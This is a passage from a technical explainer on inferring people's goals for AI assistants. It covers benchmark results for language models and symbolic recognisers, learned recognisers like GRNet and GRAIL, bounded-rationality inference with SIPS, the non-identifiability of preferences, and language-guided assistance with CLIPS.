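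| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 89.1% | about 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 54.3% | 94.2% | 98–134 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 32.1% | 66.3% | about 16 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 32.1% | about 10 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 23.9% | roughly 500–620 |

With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS scored well above landmark counting, but it also returned more goals per problem, an average of 4.9 against 1.3. In Blocks World it returned 6.6 of about 20 goals. A random selection of that size would include the true goal about a third of the time, and GPT-OSS included it 63% of the time, so it was getting some information from the actions. However, an assistant that had to pick one of the returned goals at random would be right more often with landmark counting, 39% of the time against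 28%. Campus is a more extreme case, where GPT-4o scored 100% with 10% of the actions visible because it nearly always returned both possible goals.

An assistant can consider several goals, though, and a set of five that includes the true one may be more useful than a single wrong answer. Landmark counting left the true goal out of its top choices in 55% of the problems at this level. Whether that matters depends on how much probability the assistant still gives to lower-ranked goals, and neither accuracy nor precision measures this.

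With more actions visible, the models diverged. GPT-OSS narrowed its answers to 1.3 goals and overtook landmark counting on precision when given whole plans. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 47% to 37% between the first two levels, because it cut its answers from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often left out the true one, but its accuracy then recovered. GPT-4o returned fewer goals as it received more actions, without becoming more likely to include the right one. On the dock robots, its accuracy stayed between about 25% and 36% however much of the plan it was given, while GPT-5.4 rose from 25% to 54% and GPT-OSS from 74% to 93%. Qwen often returned no goals at all.

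GPT-OSS, a small open model, may have outperformed GPT-5.4 largely because it reasoned for longer, so the result does not show that it is better at goal recognition. Gusmão and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation so that a model could not use the explanation to work out its answer. They call the effect of reversing the order an open question. But GPT-OSS generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The requested answer is short, so most of GPT-OSS's output was probably reasoning that came before it. Reasoning at length was not enough for Qwen, which generated even more tokens than GPT-OSS.

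The times also depend on the equipment. GPT-OSS and Qwen ran on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018 with 11 gigabytes of memory, and would be much faster on current hardware. Landmark counting took no longer as the number of observed actions grew, which suggests that finding the landmarks took up most of the three seconds. If a program found them in advance, it could probably update its scores quickly enough to help someone crossing a kitchen, while GPT-5.4's 16 seconds would be too slow.

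### Errors in the models' explanations

The explanations, all from Blocks World, contain several kinds of error. One is confabulation, in which a model gives a plausible but false justification. After an agent put down block D, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal placed D in a way that set it apart from the others, although several goals involved that block. In another problem, it gave a wrong goal a score of 1.0 and justified this by citing two blocks the agent had not touched. With the payoffs used earlier, an assistant would have acted on that score without asking.

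Models were also overconfident when they had few observations. After an agent picked up block O, GPT-4o settled on one goal although others fitted equally well. GPT-5.4 narrowed one problem to a handful of candidates, including the true goal, and then chose the wrong one. All four models also paid less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour whichever came first. An assistant could detect this bias by querying the model again with the goals in a different order, but that would multiply the compute time.

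Other errors came from losing track of the blocks. With every action visible, GPT-5.4 still misplaced one block when it inferred a ten-block tower. Language models have similar trouble when they write their own plans. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reports that 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule of the task by the first action. Recognition should be easier, since the model only has to follow actions that someone else has chosen, but it still has to keep track of where everything is after each one.

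Some of the errors are partly due to the prompt, which did not mention that actions might be missing. When an agent seemed to pick up a second block while still holding the first, Qwen declared the sequence impossible and gave no answer. GPT-OSS once gave all 21 goals the same score after a similar gap. These failures are weak evidence about an assistant that watches someone continuously. Another of GPT-5.4's errors would be hard for any observer to avoid. The agent had finished a three-block tower, but the model treated it as part of a taller tower that was also on the list of goals. Nothing in the observed actions showed that the agent had stopped.

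The explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their scores, because they came afterwards. They do show that scores adding up to 1 need not be useful as probabilities. In one problem, GPT-OSS counted how many facts of each goal were already true and divided by the total for all the goals. It correctly ranked one goal first, with a score of 3/35, or 8.6%. An assistant that took this score literally would believe that the goal was probably wrong. Gusmão and colleagues compared only each answer's top-ranked goals and did not test whether the scores were calibrated, so we don't know from their results whether any of these models could supply the belief that an assistance game needs.

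### What the benchmark leaves out

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's leading model when Gusmão and colleagues ran their tests. AI companies have released stronger models since, but there seem to be no published results for them on this benchmark. The weaknesses of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, especially those that reason before answering. Gusmão and colleagues also ran each problem only once per model, and did not replace the familiar names of blocks and trucks with meaningless ones, a change that made language models much less accurate in earlier studies of planning.

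All the observed actions were recorded correctly, whereas a kitchen camera might mistake salt for sugar. They also came from random points in each plan, as in Ramírez and Geffner's tests. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, call this offline recognition. In online recognition, the program receives every action from the start and must answer again after each one, without knowing how many remain. An assistant faces the online problem, and an accuracy of 67% with a random tenth of the actions does not show how well GPT-OSS would do with the first tenth.

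Another concern is that planners generated the behaviour. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that the standard datasets are biased because the planners all search in a similar way, and because the datasets don't test a recogniser on different plans for the same goal. A recogniser could do well on these plans and fail when someone takes a different but equally efficient route. In one example, the researchers generated five plans for building the same stack of four blocks and hid half the actions in each. The landmark recogniser identified the goal from only one plan.

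They then did this for a whole dataset. With half of the actions visible, the landmark recogniser's precision was 90% if it had to be right on only one of the five plans, and 54% if it had to be right on all five. With 10% visible, the figures were 57% and 13%. Abdelwahed and colleagues take the drop from the first criterion to the second as a sign of planner bias.

Part of this is arithmetic. Even without any bias, a recogniser with an independent 70% chance of being right on each plan would get all five right only 17% of the time. Different actions were also hidden in each plan, so some of the variation comes from which actions remained visible. Comparing typical performance on the new and old plans is a better test. When three correct answers out of five were enough, accuracy, measured over all candidate goals, was 82% with 10% of the actions visible and 97% with half. On the older dataset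 it was 85% and 95%. So landmark counting is sensitive to which plan and which actions it sees, but there is little reason to think that the older benchmarks exaggerate its average accuracy. The five plans also provide little evidence about people, since they too came from a planner looking for the lowest-cost ways to reach each goal.

### Recognisers trained for one task

Neural networks trained specifically for goal recognition are much smaller and faster than language models. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, an early comparison on five simulated tasks, Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019) found that such networks identified goals earlier and more accurately than a recogniser based on plan costs. But each network could choose only from a fixed set of goals.

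Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, removed that restriction with a system called GRNet. It takes the names of the observed actions in order and gives every fact in the task a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be part of the goal. It then adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal. Suppose an agent picks up block C, puts it on B and picks up F. The network might give "C on B" a score of 1.000 and "F on C" a score of 0.017, so a goal made up of both would score 1.017. The same network can handle any goal that combines facts it has trained on. But the total is not a probability, and adding a fact to a goal can never lower it, which tends to favour longer goals.

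Chiari and colleagues trained a separate network, called GRNet, for each of six tasks, using 55,000 examples per task, and compared these networks with landmark counting. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks. Landmark counting could return several goals and earn full credit if one was correct, while GRNet had to choose a single goal.

| Actions seen | Landmark counting | GRNet |
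|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 65% |
| 50% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 83% | 88% |

GRNet averaged 0.06 seconds per problem, and landmark counting averaged 1.16 seconds. These results can't be compared directly with those of the language models because the problems were different. With 30% of the actions visible in Blocks World, landmark counting scored 39% in this study and 56% in the one by Gusmão and colleagues.

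GRNet's training examples came from a planner called LPG. When Chiari and colleagues tested GRNet on plans from a different planner, LAMA, its accuracy was about the same, so it had not merely learned patterns specific to LPG's plans. This somewhat reduces the concern about planner bias, but LAMA also searches for efficient plans, and its plans may be no closer than LPG's to how people behave.

GRNet needs many training examples. On a satellite task, GRNet trained on a fifth of the data had an accuracy below 40% even with 70% of the actions visible, while doubling the full training set improved accuracy only slightly. *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Olivato, Chiari and colleagues, 2026) describes the need for large training sets as the main disadvantage of such systems and proposes a training method that needs fewer examples. GRNet also cannot handle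 actions or facts missing from its training data. If someone brings a new ingredient into the kitchen, a landmark recogniser needs an addition to its PDDL description, but GRNet needs new examples and more training. Generating those examples with a planner also requires the PDDL description.

Serina and colleagues adapted this approach to the online problem an assistant faces. Their system, CLERNet, makes a new prediction after every action. Each action in its training data is labeled with the parts of the goal it helps achieve, directly or through later actions. Picking up a block, for example, gets the same label as the stacking move it makes possible. The system also uses the initial state and rules out combinations of facts that cannot be true together. In their tests, it was generally faster and more accurate than the previous leading online method, which combined mirroring and landmarks.

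Learned and symbolic recognisers can also work together. *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2024) combined a trained network with classical planning and reported greater accuracy with less computation, especially on complex problems. This approach still depends on planner-made examples. A recogniser can instead learn from demonstrations of the behaviour it will have to interpret, including mistakes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) did this with imitation learning, which trains a program to copy recorded behaviour. When agents acted inefficiently or had systematic biases, its recogniser identified their goals better than standard recognisers based on reinforcement learning, although it still chose from a fixed set of goals in controlled environments.

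## Inferring goals from people who plan imperfectly

Someone making pancakes may carry the batter to the stove, realise that the butter is still in the fridge and walk back for it. A recogniser that compares plan costs treats the extra walk as evidence against pancakes, because a cook who had planned the whole task would have fetched the butter on the way. But people rarely plan a whole task. They plan a few steps, act and then plan again, so a mistake like this can be good evidence of their goal.

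*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a recogniser built on this idea. It models people who do not think far enough ahead. Habit and bias also lead people away from the best plan in consistent ways, and those departures are harder to tell apart from their goals.

### A planner that stops early

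The Boltzmann-rational model treats a person as someone who knows how good every action is and sometimes picks a worse one. SIPS puts the imperfection in the planning instead. Its simulated person searches for a plan but gives up after considering a limited number of situations. The model draws this search budget, η, at random each time the person needs a plan:

η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q)

Here q is the probability of continuing after each situation, and the search ends when the person has failed to continue r times. The main experiments set r to 2 and q to 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 situations.

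The search itself is a variant of A*, a standard planning algorithm that always explores the most promising situation next. To judge how promising a situation s is for goal g, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough estimate of the remaining cost, h(s, g). SIPS chooses at random, with a strong preference for low totals:

P(explore s next) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g)) / γ)

At γ = 0.1, the usual setting, a situation that looks one step worse is about 22,000 times less likely to come next. Most of the simulated person's mistakes therefore come from stopping early or from a misleading estimate. In a maze, for example, the estimate might be the distance to the goal ignoring walls and doors, which can lead someone to a locked door without the key.

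When the budget runs out, the person follows the plan that leads to the last situation explored. They search again when they finish the plan or if something unexpected happens. The world still needs a PDDL description.

### Tracking guesses with particles

Inferring the goal exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every plan the person might have made at every step, and there are far too many. A particle method uses a sample instead. Each particle is a guess at the goal and the plans the person has made so far, weighted by how well it fits the observations. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of its particles divided by the total weight of all particles.

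SIPS works as follows:

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior probabilities.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan already covers this moment. If it doesn't, run the simulated person's search and add the result to the plan.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the state that the particle predicted. In the experiments, each true-or-false fact that a particle gets wrong divides its weight by 19.
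4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the old one in proportion to weight. This is resampling, and it removes poor guesses and copies good ones.
5. After resampling, try changing some particles, which is called rejuvenation. One type of change gives a particle a new goal, usually one close to the person's current state, and a new history of plans to match. Another returns to roughly the point where the particle's predictions went wrong and plans again from there. SIPS accepts or rejects each change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the particles a fair sample of the true Bayesian probabilities.

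Most of the reduction in planning comes from the second step. The cost-difference method plans all the way to every goal after every action, while SIPS extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it. Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, quotes Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, as saying that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

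Suppose a recogniser has ten particles for pancakes and ten for an omelette, and the person reaches for flour. If six pancake particles and one omelette particle predicted this, and the rest lose nearly all their weight, the probability of pancakes is about 6/7, or 86%. The exact answer, using the earlier likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.05, is 92%. Small samples can produce much larger errors. If each omelette particle has a 5% chance of predicting the flour, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does. The omelette's probability then drops to almost zero, and resampling may delete all its particles. Only rejuvenation can then restore the omelette as a possible goal.

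### Noise in planning and noise in acting

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in a maze with doors, keys and three gems, where each key opens one door and is then used up. In one run, an agent that wants the blue gem picks up a key, walks past a second one, opens a door and then turns back for the second key, which it also needs. SIPS at first ranks the yellow gem as the most likely goal but switches to blue when the agent turns back.

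The main baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which here applies Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann model of single actions. It still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent had turned back. This model treats walking back as a series of separate slips, and the baseline's settings made each slip quite likely. A gem was worth 1 and lost 10% of its remaining value with each step of delay. If the yellow gem is 20 steps away, its value is 0.122, or 0.098 if the agent steps back first. With the β of 5 used here, a step forwards is only about 12% more likely than a step backwards.

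The same discounting led the baseline to favour the red gem at first. It was the closest gem, so the agent had more to gain from each step towards it, and under the model an agent seeking that gem was less likely to make mistakes.

Giving each step a fixed cost avoids these problems but creates another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also adapted the cost-difference method as a baseline, in the simpler form that subtracts the lowest cost of reaching each goal. Suppose an agent walks eight steps past a key that it needs for the blue gem but not for the yellow one. Each step adds 2 to the cost of getting the blue gem, one for the step and one for walking back, so at β = 1 blue ends up about nine million times less likely than yellow. As the agent walks back, each step adds 2 to the cost of getting the yellow gem, and the two goals become equally likely only when it reaches the key. In their test,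 this baseline was likewise overconfident about yellow and slow to recover. A Boltzmann model with fixed step costs and no discounting would behave much the same.

SIPS can explain the whole detour as the result of one short search by the agent. An agent that wanted the blue gem but planned only as far as the first door would not have noticed that it needed another key. SIPS therefore still gives the blue gem some probability while the agent walks past the key. Turning back makes little sense for an agent that wants the yellow gem.

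The methods differ more when an agent makes a mistake it cannot undo. In another run, an agent used its only key on a door near the blue gem and could no longer reach any of the gems. SIPS had identified blue as the goal two steps earlier, which might be enough time for an assistant to warn someone. The action-noise baseline inferred red. The plan-cost baseline, which assumes that every goal is still achievable, returned to equal probabilities for all three gems. In a similar run where the agent could still reach only the yellow gem, the plan-cost baseline inferred yellow. An assistant that reasoned this way would mistake the only goal a person could still reach for the one they wanted.

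### Results from 2020

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the recognisers with people. Eight people (five, according to the supplement) watched ten runs in the maze, six of which contained mistakes or failures, and rated how likely each gem was to be the goal at every sixth step. The correlation with their average ratings was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the action-noise baseline. Mistakes therefore seem to affect SIPS's estimates much as they affect people's. Its probabilities may still be poorly calibrated, because people's ratings may be too.

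The tests of accuracy and speed used both efficient and imperfect behaviour generated by planners. The imperfect behaviour came from the same model of a person that SIPS assumes, which gave SIPS an advantage. The table shows how often each recogniser ranked the true goal first after a quarter and three-quarters of a run. One version of the baseline had access to all the test runs in advance, which no real assistant could have.

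| Task | Recogniser | Correct after ¼ | Correct after ¾ | Start-up, seconds | Each later step, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors and keys (3 goals) | SIPS | 74% | 74% | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| | Action noise | 33% | 33% | 3,326 | 0.12 |
| | Action noise, advance access | 44% | 80% | 150 | 0.12 |
| Block Words (5 goals) | SIPS | 78% | 91% | 21 | 2.5 |
| | Action noise | 42% | 56% | 687 | 0.27 |
| | Action noise, advance access | 73% | 96% | 22 | 0.05 |
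| Server attacks (20 goals) | SIPS | 65% | 87% | 375 | 6.6 |
| | Action noise | 5% | 5% | 18,038 | 0.75 |
| | Action noise, advance access | 94% | 100% | 98 | 0.02 |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise the average time per step, which spreads the start-up time over the whole run. By that measure, SIPS took 0.86 seconds in the doors-and-keys task and the ordinary baseline took 154. In the server task SIPS averaged 28 seconds. But a program can often do its start-up work before the person begins. After start-up, the baseline was faster because it only had to look up stored values. In the large doors-and-keys and server-attack tasks, however, it did no better than chance because its calculations had not converged. In a taxi task with only 125 states, they converged, and three-quarters of the way through a run the baseline was right 92% of the time and SIPS 67%.

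The plan-cost baseline was usually more accurate than SIPS but much slower. On imperfect behaviour in the server task, it was right 100% of the time after three-quarters of a run, compared with 80% for SIPS, but it took 332 seconds per step, while SIPS took 3.9. Most of the tasks had no irreversible mistakes, so these averages don't reflect SIPS's main advantage.

They do reveal a weakness that matters for an assistance game. Halfway through the imperfect server runs, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 80%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. With that average, a spread this wide is possible only if nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so SIPS had practically ruled out the true goal in about one run in five. The plan-cost baseline gave the true goal an average of 99% at the same point. A likely cause is that SIPS had only ten particles per goal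 and ran without rejuvenation, which the researchers had found hard to tune. Without rejuvenation, a goal that had lost all its particles could not return.

SIPS also did fairly well on the behaviour of five people who each completed tasks in the maze and in Block Words. Three-quarters of the way through each run, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of maze runs and 73% of Block Words runs. However, the researchers recorded a person's actions once the person had achieved the goal, so these runs seem to leave out the failures that SIPS should handle best.

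The accuracy of SIPS also depends on how people judge their own progress. When simulated agents in Block Words judged progress only by counting the completed parts of the goal, they behaved so erratically that SIPS inferred the right goal 37% of the time, even when it assumed the same rule. SIPS also needs a fixed list of possible goals, though a later version does not.

### Learning a person's habits

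The random errors in SIPS cannot represent a consistent habit. Suppose a shop lies to the north-east of someone's home and their workplace to the south-east. Walking north and then east to the shop is the same distance as walking east and then north, but they always go north first because that route passes through a park. If they set off to the east, they are probably going to work. A recogniser that assumes efficient walking would assign both destinations the same probability, and so would SIPS, because its search does not favour one equally short route over another.

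Elhadad and colleagues designed GRAIL for cases like this one. It learns a separate policy for each goal from recordings of an agent pursuing that goal. To recognise a goal, it picks the one whose policy predicts the observed actions with the smallest average squared error. This step takes a quick calculation for each goal and requires no planning.

Three methods were tried for learning the policies from recorded behaviour. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works similarly but also learns a reward that explains the behaviour. The baseline, GRAQL, does not use the recordings and learns the value of each action for each goal by trial and error.

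In a grid-world version of the walk to the shop, all three forms of GRAIL identified every goal correctly from the first 20% to 40% of a route. GRAQL did no better than guessing between the two goals. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was about 0.3 to 0.5.

In another test, the agent wasted time by turning around before each action but otherwise took the shortest path. The table gives F1 scores with six possible goals.

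| Behaviour | Share of route seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Wasteful | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Efficient | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

GRAIL's advantage was clearest when behaviour was wasteful and there were many goals. With only two goals and 10% of a wasteful route observed, GRAQL scored slightly higher than cloning (0.83 against 0.80) and much higher than the other two. Cloning was by far the fastest to train. It needed seven recordings and about five seconds per goal, while GRAQL needed about 300 seconds.

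These tests were favourable to GRAIL because the training and test routes came from agents with the same scripted habits in the same small grid. A person might change their route when it rains, or have different habits in a different kitchen. GRAIL's scores are also not probabilities, and Elhadad and colleagues leave calibration to future work. Most importantly, every recording was labelled with the agent's goal.

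### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Without such labels, an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour is not enough to do this. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function representing what the person wants and p is a "planner" that includes all the person's biases and turns R into behaviour. The observer sees only that behaviour, p(R).

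For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. So even an observer who knew exactly what someone would do in every situation could not rule out any reward. Whatever an assistant did, it could not rule out losing at least half as much reward as in the worst possible case.

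In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. If she calls, she may want to win money and believe she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are exact opposites, but each explains her call when combined with the matching belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out some absurd ones, which are about as simple as any. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One absurd explanation is that a person wants nothing and merely follows a fixed set of rules, and another is that they want only to do whatever they in fact do. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), which takes hardly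 any extra code because it only adds two minus signs. In the mirror image, the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, but is bad at getting it in exactly the way that produces the same behavior.

The argument from simplicity is weaker than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they call their case "mostly qualitative". If brains really do contain something like goals and a planner, a program with both parts might be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. Physics also allows absurd explanations, such as one that writes the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and leaves nothing for the laws to explain, but few physicists take this as a reason to give up on simplicity.

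A physicist can usually treat two theories that predict the same events as interchangeable, but an assistant can't, because it acts on only one part of its explanation, the reward. If it chose the mirror-image explanation, in which the reward is reversed, it would predict the person perfectly and work against them. The sensible explanation is only a few symbols shorter, so preferring simpler explanations gives little protection against this mistake.

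Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Humans must share many of these, since they often agree about what other people want. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions in simulated grid worlds. They assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn their biases from those. In both cases, a neural network learned the person's planner, and the program then searched for rewards that would explain the behaviour.

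The simulated people included some who were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by small rewards nearby, with and without random errors. An assistant that acted on the inferred rewards earned an average of 90% of the maximum reward when it had learned from tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it had assumed near-optimal behaviour. Networks trained on the standard assumptions did worse, with 80% when behaviour was assumed to be Boltzmann-rational and 67% when it was assumed to be perfect. When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point and gave the program no known rewards, the average fell to 3%, much as the theorem would suggest.

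For biased people who made no random errors, however, an exact planner that ignored the biases earned 88% to 99%, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned 81% to 92%. The errors from approximating a planner with a network outweighed the benefit of modelling the bias. But the exact planner did very badly with some people who made random errors, earning as little as 9%. The network also learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, far more than most people could provide. Some learned assistants get the same kind of information from recordings of people working towards goals that researchers have set.

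Goal recognisers also avoid the theorem by making normative assumptions. The goal set might contain pancakes and omelettes but not "anything except pancakes", and the human model assumes that people try to reach their goals. It is still an open question how much harm a slightly wrong human model can do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that inference based on perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption, while the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a wrong value of β still leads to a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

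Other errors are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far an inferred reward can be from the true one. The distance is zero when the two rank all policies the same way. They concluded that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their analysis covers a huge range of possible rewards, whereas a recogniser choosing between three gems has fewer ways to be wrong, since a distorted estimate may still point to the right gem.

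A short list of possible goals doesn't help when a mistake in pursuing one goal looks the same as correctly pursuing another. Someone making pancakes who adds salt where the recipe calls for sugar may have picked up the wrong jar or may prefer savoury pancakes. An assistant could ask, but to interpret the answer it would need assumptions about how people's words relate to what they want.

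## Combining actions with ambiguous instructions

People who want help usually ask for it, but their requests are often unclear without knowing what they are doing. Someone who has put three plates on a table might ask a robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request leaves out the number, but the plates suggest three of each. The request also helps show that the person is setting the table, since someone who only wanted to put plates out would not need cutlery. To use both sources, an assistant needs a model of how a goal leads to actions and to words.

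*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind called CLIPS. The plates are one of its test problems. CLIPS extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the recogniser that models people who plan only a few steps ahead.

### A person who plans for two

CLIPS assumes that the person makes a plan for both parties, carries out their own share and mentions part of the plan aloud. The model has five steps:

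1. The person has a goal g. CLIPS gives every goal on its list the same probability at the start.
2. The person works out a joint policy π for reaching g, which covers the robot's actions as well as their own.
3. They act according to π and expect the robot to do so too.
4. If they decide to speak, they look ahead along the plan and pick out the salient actions. In a gridworld, these include picking up keys and unlocking doors but not walking. They choose a few at random and form a command, such as "hand over a key that is blue".
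5. They put the command into ordinary words.

The joint policy is Boltzmann-rational, with Q now standing for a cost:

π(aᴴ, aᴿ | s) ∝ exp(−β · Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ))

Here aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the robot's, and ∝ means "proportional to". Q is the expected cost of reaching the goal after both actions. CLIPS considers 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and updates their probabilities as the person acts.

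When a cook leaves the butter for the robot to fetch, the cost-difference method counts this as evidence that the cook isn't making pancakes. Planning for both the cook and the robot avoids this problem, because leaving the butter is a sensible division of labour in a joint plan. The designer still has to make an assumption about how much work people will hand over. In the gridworld, CLIPS considers four sets of costs, all of which make picking up a key five times as costly for the person as for the robot. This lets it account for people who delegate more than an equal share of the work.

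A language model is involved only in the fifth step. It calculates P(u | c), the probability that someone would express command c with the exact words u, after seeing 12 or 18 examples of commands and their phrasings. CLIPS then adds up the commands that could have led to those words:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π), summed over the commands c

The planner works out which doors and keys matter, so the language model can be small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two older OpenAI models, one with 6.7 billion parameters. They chose models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because such training can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

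Suppose pancakes and an omelette start out equally likely, and the person asks for butter. The robot would still need to fetch butter, milk and syrup for pancakes, but only butter for an omelette. If the person mentions one needed item at random, the request has a probability of 1/3 under pancakes and 1 under omelette, so the probability of an omelette rises to 75%. But if the person is also reaching for flour, with the earlier likelihoods of 0.6 for pancakes and 0.05 for an omelette, multiplying the likelihoods of the request and the reach gives 0.2 for pancakes and 0.05 for an omelette, which makes pancakes 80% likely.

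### Why the robot's own actions are not evidence

Someone watching a person and a robot from outside can learn from both. If the two share a plan, a robot that walks towards a blue key is evidence that the plan needs one. The outside observer's update is:

P(g, π | observations) ∝ P(g, π) · ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aᴴₜ₋₁, aᴿₜ₋₁) · P(uₜ | sₜ, π) · P(aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ | sₜ, π)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms after it over all time steps t. These terms are the probabilities of the new state, what the person said (or their silence), and both parties' actions.

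The robot itself must not use this formula. It chose its actions without knowing the goal, so they reveal nothing about the goal. Its update is:

P(g, π | observations, do(aᴿ)) ∝ P(g, π) · ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aᴴₜ₋₁, aᴿₜ₋₁) · P(uₜ | sₜ, π) · P(aᴴₜ | sₜ, π)

Only the last term differs, because it leaves out the robot's action. The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an action as an intervention, meaning it is set from outside and so carries no information about its usual causes. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of rain unless someone pushed the needle down by hand.

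The mistake can prevent a robot from helping at all. Suppose two goals start out equally likely, and only the first requires the robot's help. The robot would stand still on 10% of its turns under the joint plan for the first goal, and on 90% under the plan for the second. If it waits for three turns because it is unsure, and then treats its own waiting as evidence, it will judge the second goal to be 9³ = 729 times as likely as the first. It will then be almost certain that its help isn't needed, so it has a reason to keep waiting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier work on cooperation used the outside observer's formula for agents that were taking part.

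The robot can still learn from what follows its actions. If it hands over a key and the person puts it down, that response is evidence about the person's goal. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) makes the same point about models that predict sequences, which cannot learn from their own actions, "but only from their effects".

A learned assistant can make this mistake even if no one wrote the wrong formula. A network trained on recordings of helpers who knew the dish would learn that fetching butter usually went with pancakes. If it later fetched butter as a guess, it might become more confident that the person wanted pancakes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls this auto-suggestive delusion and shows that further training on the model's own interactions can remove it. This training needs relatively little data because the model has already learned the task's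 structure from the recordings.

### Acting on the belief

CLIPS chooses the robot's action by minimising expected cost:

best aᴿ = the action with the lowest Σ wᵢ · Qᵢ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

Each i is a combination of a goal and a policy, and wᵢ is its current probability. This is the QMDP rule from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). Fern and colleagues used a score of the same form for their assistant.

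The rule accounts for all the likely goals at once, which can make the robot cautious. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two of them. One gives the quickest route to the blue gem, which CLIPS infers is the more likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS opens the other door, which leads to both gems. A variant that pursued a single goal, picked at random in proportion to its probability, opened the riskier door 66% of the time.

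However, as described earlier, the QMDP rule assumes that all doubt will vanish after one step, so it gives no value to gathering information. In the tiger problem, which Sutton and Barto include in their teaching slides, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Listening identifies the right door 85% of the time. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the tiger −100, listening −1 and standing still 0. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one is worth −45 on average. Under the QMDP rule, listening is worth 9 and standing still is worth 10, because both values assume that the tiger's location will be known next turn. An agent that follows the rule therefore stands still forever.

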